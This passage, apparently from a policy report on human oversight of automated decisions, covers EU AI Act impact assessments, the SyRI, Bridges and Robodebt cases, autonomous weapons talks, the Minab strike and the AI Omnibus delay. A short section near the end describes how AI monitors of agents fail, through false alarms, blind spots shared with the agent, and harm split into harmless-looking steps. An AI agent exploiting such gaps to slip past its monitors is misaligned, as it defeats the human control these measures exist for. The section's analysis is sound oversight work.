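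Finally, someone has to decide whether to use the system at all, which means comparing it with alternatives such as random checks on the officials whose corruption worried the state. This question is worth asking before the purchase as well as at the end.

### Article 27 and HUDERIA

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these include public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank in the recruitment example would therefore need an assessment for its credit-scoring software but not for its hiring software, although both are high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended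 the Act so that the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

HUDERIA is a voluntary method that the Council of Europe's Committee on AI adopted in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them.

| | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on the deployers it covers | Voluntary |
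| Timing | Before first use, with updates if the facts change | Throughout the system's life |
| Rating harm | Deployers describe specific risks, with no set scale | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability |
| Consulting people | Suggested in the Act's preamble | One of the four parts |
| Whether to use AI at all | No express question | Part of the opening analysis |
| Outside check | Deployers send the results to a regulator | None |

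HUDERIA offers the better method and article 27 is backed by a regulator, so it makes sense to answer article 27's questions with HUDERIA's method, but nothing obliges deployers to do so. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their human oversight measures, in line with the provider's instructions, but not to show that the measures work, so a city could copy the description from the manual. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the 2026 amendment gives deployers "greater allowances" for these assessments. The duty does not yet apply, so there is no record of how well deployers carry it out. The best evidence on the quality of assessments therefore comes from older procedures that courts have examined.

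### Powers once a system is in use

An impact assessment predicts a system's effects, and someone has to check the prediction against what happens. Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions access to the documents that the Act requires companies and agencies to keep about listed high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendment, these institutions request the documents from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. This could help a small equality body that does not know which documents exist, but it also makes that body depend on the regulator's diligence. The body can still use any power it has under other laws to question a company directly. If the documents do not show whether a system violated someone's rights, the body can ask the regulator to organise a technical test, which could reveal a difference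 in error rates.

Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain what role a listed high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of the system's output, so it would suit the Dutch parents whose files an official checked. It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet, because lawmakers postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Each explanation also covers only one decision. Applicants may learn that their address counted against them, but not that the same was true for everyone in their district, unless a charity or trade union compares many explanations.

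Public registers, which the UN human rights office also recommends, let outsiders see which systems exist. Public authorities in the EU will have to enter their high-risk systems in a database, with a summary of the impact assessment, though entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. Registers are incomplete if agencies don't submit their records. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

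Auditors can examine an agency's software without waiting for a complaint or relying on the agency's own account of it. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six failed basic requirements, for example on preventing bias or controlling access to data. The selection was small, but the result suggests agencies often fail to find such problems themselves.

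Auditors need access, which an agency can secure most easily before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract can give the agency and its auditors the right to test the software, see error rates for different groups and receive the records needed to explain a decision. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that the data, documentation and expertise behind one decision may be spread over several layers of contracts. The right to inspect must therefore also apply to subcontractors. A small town may lack the bargaining power to demand this from a large technology company, so public bodies have reason to buy together or agree on standard terms.

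### SyRI: a human check that nobody could verify

SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, let public agencies pool their records. A group of agencies asked the social affairs minister to approve each project, and in practice every project covered what the authorities considered a problem district. A foundation that handled data for municipalities combined the files, replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. The foundation then decoded the records of everyone above a cut-off score and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. The analysts looked for false hits and decided who deserved investigation, and the agencies received a "risk report" on each of those people.

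The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and several privacy groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, warned in a brief that such tools threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated article 8 of the ECHR, on private life, because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. The judges still accepted much of the state's case, agreeing that fraud was costly, that the government was right to use new technology against it, and that the government did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

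The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour, so the judges could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. People did not learn that the agencies had processed their data, or that a report about them could stay in a register for two years. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister consisted largely of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out a privacy impact assessment for the legislation, but not for any of the five individual projects the court knew of.

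The state relied on human involvement at two points. The analysts checked for errors, and an agency had to investigate any discrepancy before taking a decision with legal consequences. The court considered the analysts' check insufficient against the risk of bias, because the public could not see how they made the final selection and the people concerned were never told the outcome. The court also found the agency's later investigation insufficient to justify the law, since a risk report had a significant effect on someone's private life even if nobody acted on it. It left open whether SyRI made automated decisions under article 22 of the GDPR.

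The judges might have given human checks more weight if outsiders could have examined them. They wrote that the law needed either insight into the model or further safeguards to compensate for the secrecy. They declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. However, the judgment did not ban risk profiling in general or cover the tax administration's separate model for childcare benefit.

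### Bridges: what the police did not know about their software

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on a van or a pole picked out faces in a crowd, and software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. If it found a likely match, an officer compared the two pictures and, if convinced, could alert colleagues nearby. The software deleted everyone else's facial data almost immediately. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

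Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said he walked within ten feet of the van while shopping in December 2017. The software produced ten possible matches that day, of which eight were correct, and the police made two arrests. Bridges was not among the matches, but he challenged the practice with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

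The court held that the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", because officers had too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One category, "persons where intelligence is required", could cover anyone who interested the police. The force's privacy impact assessment included this category, but its later data protection impact assessment left it out. The court found the later assessment legally defective because the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the technology complied with article 8.

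The remaining successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to consider in advance how a policy may affect different groups. The force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, although nobody had shown that it was. A police officer testified that he saw no bias, noting that 98.5 per cent of the 208 false alerts involved white people. But he did not know how many people of each ethnicity had walked past, because the software had deleted their data.

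That gap makes the figure almost meaningless. It amounts to about 205 white people and three others. If 95 per cent of the passers-by were white, the others were less than a third as likely as white people to set off a false alert, but if 99.5 per cent were white, the others were nearly three times as likely. The supplier could have helped by disclosing its training data, but refused on commercial grounds. The Court of Appeal thought that the refusal might be understandable, but that the police could not delegate their own duty to a company.

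The lower court had been impressed by the "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The appeal judges gave it little weight when considering the equality duty, because that duty concerns what an authority finds out beforehand, and checking each match supplies none of that information. They added that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, which is why judges in England warn juries about such evidence. On privacy, they considered it a crucial protection that the software deleted unmatched faces without any human seeing them.

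Bridges won only part of his case. The court rejected his argument that the use of the technology was disproportionate, as SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) reported. The only remedy was a declaration, so the force could resume using the technology with better rules and proper testing. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software with known faces, which avoids the problem of deleted data. It found that Black people were more likely to trigger false alerts at low match thresholds, but that there was no statistically significant difference at the setting the police used. An officer reviewing individual alerts could not have worked out that fairness depended on the threshold.

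### Weaknesses and proposed remedies

Secrecy obstructed both courts, and they made the public authority bear the consequences, which gives agencies a reason to insist on access when they buy software. The Dutch government's fear that fraudsters would exploit a published model is a stronger reason for secrecy than a supplier's wish to protect its product. But an agency can publish the kinds of data it uses and its error rates while keeping exact thresholds confidential. It can let an independent inspector see the rest, much as the CJEU requires for trade secrets.

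Regulators need money and engineers to inspect AI systems. In 2026 EU lawmakers said they were delaying the high-risk rules partly because national authorities had been set up late, so some countries had hardly begun to build this capacity. Marciniak argues for public technical expertise that is independent of the companies under examination. Regulators could save money by testing a widely used product once and sharing the results, although each deployer would still have to check its own data and procedures. Machine-readable assessments, which Kandikatla and Radeljić describe, might help a small staff compare thousands of them, but would also be easier to fill in with software.

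Token assessments are harder to prevent, because they can look like conscientious ones. South Wales Police did an "initial" equality assessment in April 2017, saw no cause for concern and never did another. BIICL wants a named expert to take responsibility at every stage, and warns that assessors who use AI tools may accept plausible text without checking it. The advice is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it produces better assessments. Making each assessment testable would probably do more good. If an agency had to predict its error rate for each group and publish the actual rate a year later, a careless forecast would be embarrassing. The 2026 amendment removes one obstacle to this by letting deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

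None of this helps people who do not know that software affected them. South Wales Police put up notices and handed out cards, yet the court thought it likely that many passers-by never realised the cameras were scanning them. Individual notices work better for a benefit decision than for a crowd, and the AI Act will require them for decisions about people in the uses it lists. Where individuals cannot know, organisations need to be able to sue on their behalf. The Dutch court found the claims of two individuals inadmissible but heard those of the campaign groups, which did not have to produce anyone whom SyRI had wrongly accused.

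## When AI systems decide faster than people can check

Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 10,000 cases a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking every case would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 167 reviewers who each spend six hours on files. An agency with 20 reviewers could still have someone look at each case, but only for about 43 seconds. That is long enough to read a summary on a screen but not to open the original records. Such records probably helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County notice wrong risk scores.

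### Too many decisions for 20 reviewers

The agency could hire the other 147 reviewers. If each costs 50,000 euros a year, checking all 2.5 million decisions made in 250 working days would cost about 3.30 euros per decision. An agency that calls full checking impossible may therefore mean that it does not want to pay. This option treats everyone alike, and nobody has to know their rights to benefit from it. But reviewers who often overturn correct decisions will add errors, however many the agency hires. If the volume rises to 100,000 decisions a day, the agency will need nearly 1,700 reviewers.

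At six minutes per case, the existing 20 reviewers can check a random sample of 1,200 cases a day. If the software gets 3 per cent of its decisions wrong, 300 people a day receive a wrong decision, and the sample will contain about 36 of them. The other 264 benefit only if the agency traces the cause and reopens similar cases. Sampling is good at finding faults that recur. A fault that affects five people a day has a 53 per cent chance of being missed in one day's sample but only a 4 per cent chance of being missed five days in a row, assuming reviewers recognise it when they see it. Sampling therefore protects claimants as a group, but someone outside the sample still needs to know the reasons for the decision and to have a person reconsider it on request.

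Reviewers could instead check only the cases that a warning tool flags as doubtful. If the 1,200 flagged cases include 240 of the 300 wrong ones, this is far better than random sampling. But the other 60 people would have no chance of a check, and they may share a trait, such as names that the software handles badly. A tool might well have missed Bismillah Bee's case, because Samagra Vedika presented a false match as a fact. The agency should therefore reserve some of its reviewers' time for unflagged cases.

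A second program could check all 10,000 cases as they happen, for instance by comparing each decision with the records behind it. It could hold back suspicious decisions before they harm anyone, but it wouldn't replace human review for people who contest a decision.

The agency could also slow down and issue only the 1,200 decisions a day that its staff can check. Whether this helps people depends on the decision. A family waiting for a food card goes hungry, whereas someone waiting for a demand to repay old benefits loses nothing. A compromise is to let the software approve applications immediately and have a person check only the refusals, as the humanitarian aid model *AllotNet* does. If the software would refuse a fifth of applicants, checking those 2,000 cases takes 34 reviewers instead of 167. Some people will receive money by mistake, but a person will check every case before the agency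 refuses it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued demands that could have waited. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the public inquiry.

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only their income over longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread that income evenly across the fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and lawfully received benefits for the other six, the software treated them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing, and calculated a debt. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence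 "patently unreliable" in the preface to its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined this kind of mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or could not find the records, the software could raise a debt from the average. *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that officials removed people from the process so that the department could make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it usually made in a year. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, a limited release had grown to more than 20,000 notices a week in the weeks before Christmas 2016.

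Spending six minutes on each of 20,000 notices a week would have required about 67 reviewers, each working 30 hours a week on files. That check would have achieved little, because an officer who looked only at the averaged income could have confirmed only that the software had done the division correctly. Obtaining real payslips might have taken an hour per case, which would have required about 670 reviewers. At A$100,000 each, they would have cost A$67 million a year, while the scheme raised debts averaging nearly A$400 million a year. The government could have afforded proper checks, but they would have shown that many of the debts did not exist.

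People who complained sometimes reached a human. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no reason for the debt and, for certain periods, no telephone number. The department hired temporary staff who lacked the expertise to handle the large number of inquiries. The commission heard that officials refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. Like Bee, people had to disprove a claim that the state had never properly established.

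The government kept the scheme going through nearly three more years of criticism. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, then settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Holding individuals to account took even longer. In 2026, more than a decade after officials conceived the scheme, Australia's anti-corruption commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had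 referred to it (NACC, 2026).

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The commission's recommendations, which the article also lists, are different and probably better: a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how automated decisions work, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. An expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the problem in a few lines of logic, whereas an officer approving one debt at a time might have taken the rule for granted.

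### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Sunil reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it. Physicians then review decisions after they are made until the 500th prescription, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

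The objection to sampling is that most people get no individual check. Staging partly answers this objection, because the physicians gather evidence about the AI before they reduce individual checks. If the evidence is good, the 5,000th patient benefits from what the physicians learned from the first 500.

Five hundred patients provide only limited evidence, however. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, physicians who recognise every mistake have a 37 per cent chance of finding none in the first 100 prescriptions, and a less than 1 per cent chance of finding none in 500. But even if they find no serious mistakes in 500 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 60 patients in every 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The mistakes may also be concentrated in a small group. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy,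 for example, and the first 500 patients may include few who are pregnant and fail to mention it.

A patient count also doesn't measure how well the AI performed. Robodebt had a limited release too, and the government expanded it anyway. Staging protects people only if a bad result stops the expansion and a substantial software change returns the pilot to the first stage. The weekly sample must also be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate promptly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 100 had an error, they would expect to see an error about every five weeks and could take months to notice that the rate had doubled.

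For acne creams, this is probably a reasonable trade-off, because the harm is usually mild and reversible, and a patient who prefers a doctor can see one. But a benefits claimant can't take their case to another welfare office. If claimants have a free-standing right to a human decision, staging does not satisfy it, because the 501st claimant has the same right as the first.

### Meaningful human control over weapons

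The right to life still applies in war, but whether a killing violates it depends largely on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and take precautions such as verifying the target.

Some weapons already act faster than a person can approve each shot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a warship half a minute after coming into view nine kilometres away. The ship's defensive gun can detect the missile and fire by itself, while a sailor watches and can cancel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, counts such a gun as an autonomous weapon. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the term covers any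 weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, including one as simple as a landmine.

Campaigners and many governments want autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treat the phrase as a placeholder and use three arguments against these weapons to specify what it requires: machines could not comply with humanitarian law, nobody would be accountable for their mistakes, and killing by machine violates human dignity. Control is perfunctory if it does not address these problems, as when an officer approves targets without the information needed to question them.

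In the ICRC's account, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, without anyone approving each strike. The commander therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. But the law makes the commander responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, so the commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This kind of control is feasible for a gun that protects a ship at sea for an hour, but hardly for drones that search a town for a week.

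The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. People would exercise much of their control before activating a weapon, as with the limits that Baum and Laux accept for a car's emergency braking. The ICRC also wants effective supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

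Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that greater precision will spare civilians. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have instead brought widespread devastation. This is a reason to be wary of promises of precision, but it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon would do worse than frightened soldiers. The ICRC's argument about targeting people is stronger. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected within seconds, and a weapon's target profile may not capture the change. Better AI could weaken this argument, but the arguments from dignity and accountability would remain.

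Human rights law limits the use of force more strictly outside war. The ICRC warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that weapons built to target people could spread to policing, where officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. This requires someone to judge whether the person in front of them is still a threat, which a weapon triggered by a human shape does not do.

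### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

By the summer of 2026 their expert group had a detailed draft. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, practical measures for exercising them, and testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but noted two gaps. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a rule limiting targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Without that rule, a weapon might attack a civilian bus because soldiers had used it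 an hour earlier. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, but Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that it was heavily watered down first.

In November the CCW's parties met in Geneva for a review conference. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, the majority then made concessions through the last night to win over Russia and the United States, including changing "protocol" to "instrument". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference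 to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by half past three.

The parties agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

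The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one. The experts previously had only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument (United Nations, 2025), but now they have to draft the instrument itself. Russia and the United States can still veto its contents and its legal force. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as earlier coalitions did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could ban more, but the two countries would probably stay out of it, as they did with the earlier treaties.

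### The Minab school strike

The CCW talks do not cover all military uses of AI. The ICRC's definition excludes software that recommends targets to people who then decide whether to attack, which is the kind of software involved in the deadliest recent controversy.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help identify targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate alone does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because many people can work at once and militaries prepare target lists before a war. Seventeen people working six hours each could have spent six minutes on each of 1,000 targets. But confirming what a building is currently used for can take hours, and at four hours per target,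 checking them all would have taken about 330 analysts working 12 hours each.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The deaths and the destruction of the school are well established. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and by September the American military had not officially accepted responsibility.

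Why it happened is less certain. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg about outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts, and too much reliance on AI for work that had previously taken analysts hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These claims come from people who should know, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. It began an investigation in March and had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, or by late November, according to Newsweek. According to a September report in Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

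How much the AI contributed is also disputed. The newsletter's headline claims that the Pentagon blames AI, but the summary beneath it lists AI as one of several causes. If the intelligence still listed the site as military, analysts without software might have made the same mistake. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. However, no report suggests that the missiles chose the school by themselves. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His account is plausible, though he was not describing the findings of an inquiry.

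If Petraeus is right, the children died even though there was a human in the loop. An officer who sees the same outdated record as the software has no independent information that would justify rejecting the target. It would therefore be more useful for investigators to ask whether anyone had recent images of the site and enough time to study them than whether a human was involved. The families cannot get an answer while the findings remain secret, which makes an effective remedy very difficult.

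American commanders have since tightened their targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The verification system could help if it compares the target list with recent images, because software can search thousands of sites for signs of a playground far faster than analysts can. It will help much less if it uses the same outdated database.

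### AI agents and the systems that monitor them

AI agents create a similar problem in civilian life, because they carry out many small steps instead of producing one recommendation. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day, such as opening a file, sending a message or making a payment. At ten seconds per action, approving all 200,000 would take 93 people, each spending six hours a day on it. They would probably also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

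Companies therefore let agents take many actions without approval and use other AI systems to monitor them. A monitor scores how suspicious each action looks, and blocks the most suspicious ones or sends them to a person. It can read everything the agents do, which no human team could. Whether people can handle its alerts depends mainly on how often it raises false alarms.

Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 actions are harmful and that the monitor catches 18 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions, reviewers receive about 2,000 false alarms a day. At six minutes per alert, the work requires 34 reviewers, and fewer than one in 100 alerts is real, which is likely to teach reviewers to dismiss alerts without checking them. If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, four reviewers can handle the alerts, and about one in 12 is real. In both cases the monitor misses two harmful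 actions a day.

A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, particularly if one company built both from the same model. If an agent fails to detect that a message is discriminatory, a closely related monitor may miss it too. Companies can reduce this risk by using monitors that work differently from the agent, having people read a random sample of the actions that no monitor flagged, and letting outsiders test the monitoring. Even a good monitor doesn't settle who is responsible for any harm the agent causes.

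Limits on what agents may do are easier to enforce than constant supervision. A company can let an agent search and draft freely but require a person's approval before it spends money, deletes records or refuses someone a service. UNESCO's Recommendation makes a similar distinction. But harm can build up from steps that each look trivial. A recruitment agent might read a CV, search for the applicant online, lower a score, and leave the applicant off a list. No single step looks like a rejection, so a rule that requires approval for rejections may never apply. The company would need to require human review based on the result (an applicant will not get an interview) rather than the name of the action.

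Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that when AI acts without human agency, "responsibility can disappear into the system". He said this is happening more often as AI agents spread in health care, finance and recruitment. In the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he insists on an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to alter or stop a system.

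A person cannot meet those conditions for each of 200,000 actions, but can meet them for the whole system by deciding what the agents may do, how sensitive the monitor should be and when to shut everything down. The rejected applicant also needs a record of what the agent looked at and did that a human reviewer can follow. Without one, the reviewer may not be able to tell which of the agent's steps kept the applicant from getting an interview.

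## Postponing oversight duties to speed up deployment

The EU's AI Act requires software that ranks job applicants to keep automatic logs of its operation. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign competent overseers. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027.

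The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly known as the AI Omnibus. Accounts differ on its adoption date because adoption took several steps. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

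### What moved and what stayed

The 16-month delay applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring, welfare, education, policing and migration. For AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the delay is 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Much of the Act still applies, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. Bans on the most harmful practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, have been in force since February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models keep their duties, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that lawmakers also added a ban on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material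 or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. A bank could probably comply by giving its recruiters a short online course. Until December 2027, the Act will not require the bank to assign competent people to oversee its ranking software.

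For some systems the postponement may be permanent. Suppose a software company sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027. The system would stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design later changed significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a bank that bought one in 2029 would have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer for it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

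The original Act already exempted older systems, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify for the exemption. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calls the exemption "a loophole" and warns that companies now have an incentive to sell their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. The size of this risk is hard to estimate because software changes often, and many systems may lose the exemption within a few years, depending on what counts as a significant change. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design alone, because fixing it could bring the whole system under the Act.

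### Late standards and missing regulators

In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up the Act's enforcement authorities. They conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without good reason.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Without a standard, a provider has to show on its own that, for example, its override screen is good enough, and it may have to redesign the screen when the standard is published.

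Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the debate puts too much blame on standards. Caroli points out that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, whereas the law cannot work without national enforcement bodies. This persuasive argument makes the postponement harder to defend, because governments gained a delay partly by failing to do their own work. Still, starting on time would have achieved less than it seems, because a bank that ignored its oversight duties in a country without a regulator would have had little to fear, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might have been able to use those duties in court.

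When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but the duties will not start early if the standards are ready in spring 2027. If the standards are late again, the same argument for postponement will apply again.

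In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendment allowed more time without fixing the law. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so one that suits hospitals may be nearly useless to the police. Few organisations are qualified to certify a product under both the AI Act and the other laws that cover it. Providers who are unsure which procedures apply may still be unsure in December 2027.

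Raposo argues that the Act is too demanding and too unclear, and does not want the original deadline restored. In Raposo's view, unclear rules protect nobody's rights well because they favour whoever has the most lawyers. The Good Lobby similarly notes that the largest companies absorb compliance costs most easily, and says the delay should be judged by whether Brussels uses the extra time to make the law work better.

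### The case for moving faster

Supporters of postponement first cite cost and competition. A small software company has to pay for documentation, testing and oversight tools before it earns anything from a system. If it cannot afford them, it may sell elsewhere or give up, leaving European agencies to buy from a few large foreign suppliers. That could make oversight worse, since small towns have little bargaining power over such suppliers. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of 5 billion euros by 2029 from the whole simplification package, which also covers cookies and data protection.

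The more serious argument is that delay harms people too. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises rights to health and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a state is also accountable if it holds back a useful system without good reason. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers if it had to wait a year for such a tool. Nobody would know whose cancers had been missed, so these women could not complain or sue as someone can after a wrongful refusal.

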